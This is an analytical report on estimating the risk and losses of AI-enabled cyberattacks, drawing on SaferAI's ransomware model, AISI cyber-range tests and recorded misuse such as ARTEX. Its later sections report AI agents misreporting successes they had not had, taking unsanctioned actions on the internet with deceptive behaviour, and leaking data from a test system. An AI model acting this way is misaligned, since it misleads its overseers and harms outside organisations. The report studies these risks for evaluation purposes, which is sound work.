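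Under this narrow definition, AI could increase the number of actors in this scenario with little change in total crime. If AI makes software flaws easier to exploit, some gangs that used to buy stolen passwords may exploit flaws instead, which would move them from another scenario into this one.

A gang's working hours allow about 150 attempts a year, records of past victims suggest 350, and the steady income needed to keep a gang together suggests 400. The team settled on 200, within a range of 75 to 500.

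The historical figure is the weakest of the three. It starts from three or four successful attacks per person per year, divides by an assumed success rate of 10%, and multiplies by ten people per gang. But several of the records count victims per affiliate, and elsewhere in the same calculation an affiliate can be a whole gang. If the records also count whole gangs as affiliates, the figure would be about 35 attempts per gang, not 350, and using it would cut the final loss estimate by more than four-fifths. However, two convicted affiliates each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which supports the per-person reading.

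The team set the probabilities of the steps as follows:

| Step | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for targets; preparing tools | 100% each | None |
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving to other computers | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
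| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%. Published data on these steps is rare, so the team often had to infer a probability from something related. For example, to support its figure for running malicious code, it used the share of companies that have monitoring software and assumed that smaller firms often lack the staff to respond to alerts in time.

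The damage per success is $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average ransom of $165,000. (The average assumes that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000.) The team then multiplied the factors, rounding the damage to $0.8 million:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, the team compared the gangs' implied income with reported payments. Each gang would take about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is a useful check on attempts and success rates taken together. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated harm. The rest is recovery costs, which the comparison does not test.

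The baseline may also already include some help from AI. The data mostly covers the two or three years before publication, and in May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in one of the team's two tests. Murray and colleagues take this low score as a sign that AI was giving attackers negligible help. If AI was helping more than that, they have set the baseline too high and underestimated the uplift.

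### From test scores to attackers

Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI systems. They chose two that AI had not yet mastered, that had objective scoring, and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies offered rewards. Its tasks had no reliable difficulty ranking, so the team made one with the help of a language model.

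The team picked ten tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asked experts how the number of gangs, their attempts, their success at each step and the damage would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. The answers form a table. When a new AI model comes out, an analyst can use its benchmark score to find new values for these factors in the table without questioning the experts again.

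Real AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result available to the team came from OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, which found the flaws in five of the 47 tasks. Ranked by difficulty, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The team added these numbers to get 113, then found the longest run of consecutive numbers starting at 1 whose sum didn't exceed 113. That run ends at 14, because 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105. The team therefore treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder, even though it had solved only two of those 14 and three harder ones. An attacker who needed the skills tested by task 41 would find the system much more useful than a score of 14 implies.

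Some factors are also only weakly related to the tasks used to estimate them. In the ransomware scenario, five of the ten factors depend on BountyBench and five on Cybench. Breaking into a web application is close to what BountyBench tests. The ransom size estimate depends on Cybench, whose cryptography puzzles might indicate the quality of the encryption, but the team concedes that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, even though the largest estimated uplift was in phishing. That estimate rests on general beliefs about a system that can solve hacking puzzles, and a company could considerably improve its model's phishing emails without moving the model up the ladder.

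### Combining the estimates

The experts gave a most likely value and a range for each factor, and a computer turned these into probability distributions. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for every factor and multiplying the values to get one possible annual loss. Each draw took all its values from the same expert, so that an expert's pessimism across several factors was reflected in the loss estimate. SaferAI represents the links between scores, steps and losses as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities.

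Multiplying the best guesses for each step can give a much higher success rate than the most likely result of a simulation. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of October 2025, the most likely values of the nine uncertain steps multiply to about 11%. The most likely simulated success rate is 1.6%, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 0.4% to 15%. A few doubtful steps pull most of the simulated rates down, while a minority of draws in which every step has a high chance of success extend the distribution upwards.

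The simulated expected annual losses for this scenario were:

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Both benchmarks saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the "saturated" case, the AI can solve every task on both ladders. Across the nine scenarios, the loss distributions almost always widened as capability rose. In the ransomware scenario, the gap between the two percentiles grew from about $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but relative uncertainty fell. The upper percentile was about 200 times the lower one for the systems of October 2025, and 96 times in the saturated case.

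These ranges express uncertainty about the average annual loss. The $1.7 billion figure means that, according to these estimates, there is a 5% chance that the long-run average is higher, not a 5% chance of losing more than $1.7 billion in a particular year. A threshold of the form "no more than Y% chance of damage above $X" needs the second kind of probability. Murray and colleagues give a claim of that kind as an example of what the method should produce, but the cyber models do not yet produce it. They contain no separate estimate of rare, extreme damage.

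### What drove the changes

To find out why losses rose, Murray and colleagues divided the change in each scenario among the four factors. When factors multiply, a fair way to divide the change is in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. In the invented example, the number of gangs grew 1.5 times, attempts 1.2 times and the success rate about 2.5 times. The success rate therefore accounts for 61% of the increase in losses, the number of gangs for 27% and attempts for 12%.

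No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts was never the largest driver, and one explanation given was the risk of attracting the police. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. If this pattern is right, a company that tests only whether its model helps attacks succeed will miss part of the uplift, because AI may also lead more people to attack, and to attack more often.

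The two apparent decreases, in ransomware against large firms and in espionage, are less convincing. Part of the explanation given was that the AI of the time would slow down or mislead expert attackers. This is possible, but a competent spy agency could stop using a tool that made its attacks less effective. The other part is that the decreases are partly an artefact of how the estimators filled in their ranges.

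For quantities such as the number of gangs, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. In an invented baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, the mean is 23.5. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of 6 to 20, the mean falls to about 12.3, a decrease of almost half even though the estimator expected an increase. A similar effect occurred in several scenarios where the baseline range was lopsided and the new range was narrow and symmetrical. It probably also lowered the estimates in some of the seven scenarios that showed uplift.

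These estimators were simulated by a language model. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The ransomware losses in the table above also come from these simulated experts, who expected much smaller increases than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the risk models can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Those comparisons also need some caution, because the artefact affects some scenarios more than others.

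### Simplifications in the risk models

Each step in the risk models either succeeds or fails, and the models assign no loss to an attack that fails at any step. In the ransomware baseline, about 8% of the 2,000 attempts a year get as far as copying the data out, and a fifth of these then fail to encrypt the systems. The baseline therefore leaves out about 32 data thefts a year, compared with 128 attacks that it counts as successful. Some gangs now prefer to steal data without encrypting anything. The survey behind the recovery costs may include partly successful attacks, but that would affect the average cost per success, not the number of victims.

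The risk models also include only one sequence of steps for each attack, though they allow for alternative techniques within a step. In the invented example, if a gang that failed to break in through a software flaw could then try a stolen password with the same 0.5 chance of success, the probability of getting in would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the expected loss would rise by half. AI may be especially useful for finding another way in when the first one fails, which a single sequence represents poorly.

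A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a deeper objection to multiplying the four factors, which is that they depend on one another. The number of attacks may rise sharply once a type of attack becomes very profitable, and victims who are losing a lot of money will improve their defences. If firms in the invented example respond to AI by pushing the chance of success at each step back down from 0.6 to 0.5, the loss is about $56 million instead of $140 million, even with more gangs making more attempts. The commenter thought it might be more informative to ask experts directly about total damage.

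A direct estimate could in principle allow for these reactions, but it would hide them. Two experts who both answered "$100 million" might have quite different attackers and defences in mind, and nobody could tell which part of the answer to revise when new data arrived. Writing down the factors at least makes the disagreement visible. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say the models could include such improvements. Their assumption may be reasonable for the first months after a release, but it is less convincing for the full year that their loss estimates cover.

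The estimates also omit the safeguards that companies build into their models. They assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous abilities, on the grounds that people can still get around the safeguards. An analyst could relax this assumption by multiplying the increase in loss by the share of attackers who gain access. If only a fifth gained access in the invented example, the loss would rise from $31 million to $53 million instead of $140 million. This share may be the most important missing number for a release decision, because safeguards are what a company can change, and OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra depended on them.

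### The "saturated" case in 2026

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best published Cybench result it used was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic runs, Claude Opus 4.5 soon solved 89%, and Claude Mythos Preview later solved all of them at the first attempt. According to AI World, Anthropic had already declared Cybench saturated when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Although the 35 challenges are not the full set, current models now meet the Cybench half of the "saturated" case for practical purposes.

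It is less clear how newer models would score on BountyBench. The Stanford AIMS Lab's task-by-task results are for agents from 2025, such as Codex CLI with o3, so they are weak evidence about newer models. Other evidence suggests that newer models would score much higher. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, and that two models then exceeded the faster trend. GPT-6 Astra has since found and exploited unknown flaws in real software. It would be surprising if such a model scored near the 12.5% that SaferAI used for 2025 systems, but this is an inference, not a BountyBench result.

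Saturation makes the ladder much less useful for a threshold on marginal risk. An analyst would have to compare the loss calculated from a new model's scores with the loss calculated from the best existing model's. If both models solve every Cybench task, the factors tied to Cybench would be the same for both, and the new model would appear to add no risk through those factors, even if it were much better at attacking real networks. SaferAI would need harder tasks and a new round of estimates to tell the two models apart.

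It is also unclear whether losses have risen as the risk models imply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the view that high scores bring immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence against SaferAI's estimates, which are of average losses over a year and assume that attackers have full access.

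Murray and colleagues propose a better test, which is to review a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly figures show no change. But for ransomware against smaller firms, the most likely loss only about doubles between the October 2025 case and the saturated one. In the surveys that SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million to $1.53 million between 2024 and 2025. Yearly changes of that size could easily hide a doubling in losses from one kind of attack.

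## Evidence on how often AI-enabled attacks occur and succeed

The yearly likelihood of harm from AI-enabled attacks depends on how many attacks people attempt and what share of them succeed. Nobody can observe either number directly. Researchers measure how often a model breaks into a test network, or how often volunteers click on a link in an email it has written. Police forces, security firms and AI developers count the attacks they learn about. An analyst needs further assumptions to turn any of these figures into a chance of harm per year, and those assumptions are often less reliable than the measurements.

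### Time horizons in hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. AISI would therefore expect the model to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in its test. The test tasks are self-contained exercises, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code.

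AISI fits a curve to the best models' horizons to estimate how quickly they double. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and three months later it cut this to 4.7 months. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that British ministers put the figure at roughly four months when they wrote to businesses in April. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the 4.7-month trend, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

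Revisions of this size change a forecast a great deal. A 16-minute horizon would grow in two years to about two hours if it doubled every eight months, but to about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI's February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. This suggested that the curve fit past models well, but the next two models still landed far above it.

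The test set also has too few hard tasks for the best models. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate, by an unknown amount, what an attacker with a larger token budget could do.

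Even an exact measure of a model's time horizon would be hard to convert into a number of crimes. If criminals mostly lack time for routine work, a model that can handle 30-minute tasks may already help them, and a longer horizon may add little. If they lack the skill to complete a break-in, the model may be of little use until it can handle tasks as long as a whole attack, at which point the number of attackers could rise sharply.

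### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on whole attacks using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through. Its corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Cooling Tower, a seven-step range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI added a harder corporate range, Zero Energy, later in the year.

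| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
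| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the success rates are imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65% for the true rate, and even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The doubling of the success rate on The Last Ones between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

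Success rates also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the first two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in the computing used during an attack improved performance by roughly the same amount, and it reports no plateau. An AI model therefore has no single success rate that an analyst could enter in a risk model.

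The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the range had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, but that it was uncertain whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A month later, AISI still had no evidence on "defended enterprise systems", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

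Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a research company's network, partly filled that gap. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range has automated protection on its computers and a dedicated workstation for administrators, and its designers left no deliberate way in. The models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password without hints from AISI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

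The network was still easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had no security team to detect and respond to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's report on the test, adds that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions sold to the public.

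In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, 6.4% of attacks succeed. If AI always succeeded at four steps inside the network (running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, mapping the network and moving to other computers) and the other steps were unchanged, the success rate would be roughly 33%, about five times as high. Security staff would stop some of those attacks, but a gang that pays a few hundred dollars per attempt can afford many more attempts than one that needs people to carry out each one.

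Success on one cyber range does not reliably predict success on another. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to finishing The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but it failed every run on Zero Energy. Estimating success rates against real companies would require knowing how many of their networks resemble each range. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own, but he did not estimate that share.

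The result bears on OpenAI's decision to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Irregular had not observed a successful attack on a fully hardened target, which put the decision in some doubt. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI thinks the models' behaviour supports the classification. It also reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI had forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts.

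Because these tests disable the models' safeguards, they are a better guide to what criminals will be able to do later than to what they can do now. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, criminals could have an open model comparable to September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh expects open models to reach that level during 2027.

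### Phishing experiments

Experiments on people test whether attackers can deceive someone into letting them in, a step that the simulated networks leave out. In the best-known experiment, which is now old, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers in 2024. Of those who received emails that AI had researched and written without human help, 54% clicked on the link, compared with 12% of a control group that received generic spam.

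The AI emails and the human experts' emails each drew clicks from 54% of their recipients, more than four times the rate for spam. For a criminal who could already write a convincing personal email, the benefit of AI was in saving time and money, which would lead to more emails rather than a higher success rate per email. The groups were small, about 25 people each, so the true click rate for the AI emails could have been anywhere from roughly a third to three-quarters.

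In 2025 Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for at least one. The rate in the first study was 54%, but the two studies used different people and different emails, so the lower figure isn't evidence that AI had become less persuasive. Click rates depend heavily on the circumstances, and an analyst who used 54% as the chance of fooling any recipient would have overestimated the rate in the second study about fivefold. Both studies also used models that are now out of date.

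A phishing email has to get through several steps before it causes a loss. If a company's email filter stops 95% of the messages and 54% of the remaining recipients click, the attacker gets a click for 2.7% of the emails sent. Some of those who click won't enter a password, and some passwords will be useless without a second form of identification. An analyst also needs a separate estimate of how many emails criminals will send in a year, which may be the quantity that AI changes most.

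### Recorded misuse

Reports of real attacks are not limited by the artificial conditions of a test. In 2025, Anthropic published two of the most detailed reports, one on the extortion of 17 organisations and one on the Chinese espionage campaign, whose operators it calls GTG-1002. These cases show that such attacks are possible and some succeed. However, calculating a success rate for the extortion attacks would require the number of organisations that the criminal tried and failed to enter, as well as the number of victims.

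Anthropic's espionage report came closer to giving a success rate. It said that the group had gone after about 30 targets and breached a small number. If that number was three, the success rate was 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 27%. But this was one campaign by a government-backed group that chose its own targets, and Anthropic caught it partway through. The rate for a criminal gang attacking ordinary firms could be quite different.

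On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to look for ways into a network. Its developer had published it in July, saying it was only for authorised security testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers had used it against organisations around the world since at least August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after picking a target. Attackers using ARTEX also stole the personal information of about 67,000 people in attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

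Some other published figures are easy to misread. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that a compromise involving customers of ConnectWise, a software company, had enabled access to more than 2,250 further organisations' systems. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the attackers had tried to sign in to that many, and did not necessarily get into all of them. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking decoy systems that it runs to attract attackers, but could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere. Similarly, in the espionage case, Anthropic found that its model sometimes reported successes it had not had. Counting successes from an agent's own records could easily give too high a total.

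The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of attempts behind the reported successes. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. The group's success rate would be 70% if it tried 200 targets, but only 0.7% if its agents scanned 20,000. Analysts also can't reliably extrapolate an annual total from this count. The same pace would produce about 4,600 breaches in 12 months, but CrowdStrike saw a burst of activity, and both the group and its potential victims would probably change their behaviour long before the year was over.

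It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. A phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a gang that runs an open model on its own computers has no account that an AI company could inspect. ARTEX is unusually visible because its agents produce a lot of traffic and its control panels are sometimes open to the internet. Any count of AI-enabled attacks will over-represent visible cases like this.

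An attack that clearly involved AI might have happened and succeeded without it. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, using AI in ten the first year and 500 the second. The number of AI-enabled attacks rises fifty-fold while the total stays the same. AI may have made some of those 500 attacks cheaper or more damaging, but the count doesn't show which.

Applying a threshold on marginal risk also requires knowing which models the attackers used. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX systems it analysed, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no observable guardrails when users presented the work as security testing. If that sample is typical, keeping the most advanced American models off the market would have prevented few of these attacks. It may not be typical, since attackers in the campaign that Amazon observed stole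 access keys to commercial models and used them to pay for further theft.

The organisations that publish these figures have interests in them. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and their data come from their own customers. AI developers can see misuse only on their own services, and they choose which cases to publish. Their reports usually describe accounts they have already shut down, so the reports also advertise their monitoring. A rise in published cases could therefore come from more attacks, better detection or a greater willingness to publish, though these interests and limits do not make the cases themselves false.

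Victims often don't report attacks. After the FBI secretly gained access to the Hive ransomware gang's systems in 2022, the FBI's director said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Multiplying reported cases by five would be a crude correction, because victims who report may differ from those who don't, and the share who report may change. If that share rose from 20% to 30%, reported attacks would rise by half even if the actual number of attacks stayed the same.

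### Whether attacks have become more common overall

Counts of all serious attacks can be made without determining whether AI was involved in each one. If AI is adding substantially to the harm, the total should eventually rise. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes such a count. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases, and judged 80 of those nationally significant.

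Those 80 cases are well below what earlier figures would suggest. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025. LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good* reports that earlier in 2026 the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, was still citing around four a week, or about 200 a year. Taken at face value, the most serious attacks fell by 60% in a year when AI's hacking ability was growing quickly. That would be evidence against any claim that better models had already caused a wave of national emergencies. But a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents could also explain the fall, and the totals alone can't rule this out.

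A moderate increase in incidents would be hard to detect even if the definitions stayed fixed. When the expected number of incidents is 80, chance alone can move a year's count by about 18 in either direction. An AI model that raised the true rate by 15% would add only 12 incidents, which is within that range. Attacks that share a cause, such as a flaw in widely used software, would make the count vary even more. Smaller crimes are common enough to give steadier totals, but victims report them less reliably.

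The annual count also stops just before the most relevant period. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using automated tools to search for weaknesses in internet-facing systems, and some organisations lost services or suffered break-ins. None of the flaws was new, but attackers could look for them more quickly, cheaply and persistently.

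This pattern matches the Berkeley group's concern when it criticised companies for concentrating on novel attacks. It also fits poorly with the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts, in which the number of attempts was never the largest driver of losses. The NCSC gave no figures for the rise, and a few months of reports could reflect the popularity of one tool. Still, an analyst updating SaferAI's estimates would have good reason to re-examine the number of attempts.

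### Attacks that no criminal ordered

All nine of SaferAI's scenarios begin with a human attacker who wants money, secrets or sabotage. In 2026, however, AI agents acted against outside organisations without any such attacker behind them, as in the July intrusion into Hugging Face. That month, AISI's security monitoring also detected data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network. In August, the NCSC described models taking unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in some cases with "human-like deceptive behaviour".

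SaferAI's formula does not cover these events, because the number of attackers in the ordinary sense was zero. A list of scenarios drawn from past crimes would also have given a likelihood of zero. Kaplan and Garrick's method for "other" scenarios no longer applies, because it assumes that no such event has occurred.

The incidents don't give a usable rate either, because the laboratories have not published how many comparable tests they ran without trouble. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents' behaviour can't simply be extrapolated to the public versions that millions of people use. A better denominator would be the hours that capable agents spend on hacking tasks with internet access, which developers could record and report.

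### How quickly past frequencies go out of date

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). The statement is a call to action for business leaders and contains no data, so it is weak evidence by itself. AISI's experience supports the warning, since Zero Energy was beaten within the year that its builders expected it to last. In December the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

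This is a problem for estimating likelihood from past frequencies, because such estimates normally improve with more years of data. If the number of attacks doubles every year, a forecast for the coming year based on the average of the past three years would be too low by a factor of 3.4. The few years of data behind SaferAI's ransomware baseline are suitable for describing a world without useful AI, but they would be a poor guide to the coming year if attacks were growing that fast.

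A forecast based on only the latest three months would reach nearly two-thirds of the right figure. But at 80 incidents a year, three months contain about 20, and chance could move that count by nine either way. The analyst could instead keep the longer record and correct it for growth, but no source measures the growth rate of attacks. The nearest substitute is AISI's estimate of the doubling time for capability, which AISI shortened by two-fifths in three months.

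## How large cyber losses can be

Published estimates of the losses from a single attack can differ more than tenfold, mainly because analysts count different costs. Future losses are even harder to predict, because the most expensive attacks are too rare to show how much worse the next one could be.

### Which costs to count

The narrowest measure is the money that criminals receive, such as a ransom or the contents of a bank account. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) calls this the direct cost. It also counts spending on defence and the cost of responding to attacks, such as investigators, new equipment and legal fees. It leaves out what it calls indirect costs, including lost sales, deaths and stolen trade secrets, because these are harder to measure.

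When a cyberattack forces a company to stop work, lost sales may be its largest cost. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that business interruption is commonly the biggest part of a cyber insurance claim. The victim's suppliers lose orders, and its customers may have to stop work too. But adding up everyone's lost profits can overstate the harm to the economy, because some sales are only moved or delayed. If a carmaker closes its factories for a month, some drivers will buy from a competitor and others will buy later.

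Attacks on hospitals can kill patients by delaying their treatment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Those deaths came from many separate attacks, so probably none reached California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The same law also sets a threshold of $1 billion, which implicitly values a death at about $20 million. Combining deaths and financial losses into a single severity figure requires an exchange rate of this kind.

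A risk threshold set in dollars would count the cost of cleaning up after espionage but miss most of the strategic harm, which has no market price. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020, spies got into government and company networks through a widely used program. According to FDD's *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021), the breach could cost government alone hundreds of millions of dollars, but it did less economic damage than feared because it did not disrupt businesses on a large scale. The stolen information could be worth far more than hundreds of millions of dollars to a rival state.

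### Two attacks and the $1 billion line

In 2017, Russia used malicious software called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to tens of thousands of companies around the world. Soon afterwards, the risk-modelling company Cyence estimated the attack's economic cost at $850 million, The Express Tribune reported. By that estimate, the attack would fall below a $1 billion threshold.

The more familiar estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* gives this figure and places $560 million of the damage in Ukraine. The Ukrainian figure comes from a claim that the attack may have cost up to 0.5% of the country's GDP, and The Loop found no published method for it.

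FedEx first disclosed a loss of $300 million from NotPetya, but Verisk, a company that collects insurance loss data, later estimated it at about $1 billion. If Verisk is right, FedEx lost more than Cyence's early estimate for the whole world. An analyst who compared the attack's losses with a threshold within a few weeks could easily have been wrong about whether they exceeded it.

None of these figures was meant to include the losses of the victims' customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption spread to those customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reports that the 2020 version of the study put the customers' losses at $15 billion.

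The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks from 1 September 2025 because of a cyberattack. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that classifies cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly reported that the estimate includes harm to more than 5,000 other organisations, and ITPro reported that it excludes any ransom.

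City AM's *£1.9bn price tag makes JLR Britain’s most expensive cyber attack* reported that more than half of the £1.9 billion was likely to fall on the carmaker itself. National Technology News' *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers* reported that other analysts had estimated losses of around £50 million a week during the shutdown. Five weeks at that rate would come to £250 million.

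| Attack | What the estimate covers | Amount | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Damage in Ukraine | $560 million | No |
| NotPetya | Cyence's early estimate of economic costs | $850 million | No |
| NotPetya | FedEx alone | About $1 billion | Too close to say |
| NotPetya | Usual worldwide total | $10 billion | Yes |
| NotPetya | Customers of the companies hit | $15 billion | Yes |
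| Jaguar Land Rover | Five weeks at the analysts' weekly rate | £250 million (about $340 million) | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover | The carmaker's share of the Centre's estimate | Over £950 million (about $1.3 billion) | Yes |
| Jaguar Land Rover | The British economy | £1.9 billion (about $2.6 billion) | Yes |

If a threshold leaves these choices open, the same attack could therefore fall above or below it. California's law refers to property damage or loss, so a court might have to decide whether five weeks without car production qualifies.

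A risk estimate has to count the same costs as the threshold it is compared with. SaferAI's figure of $815,000 per ransomware attack on a smaller firm covers the firm's recovery and the ransom, but not its customers' losses. Comparing a total based on this figure with a threshold that includes those losses would make the risk look too small.

### The yearly cost of all cybercrime

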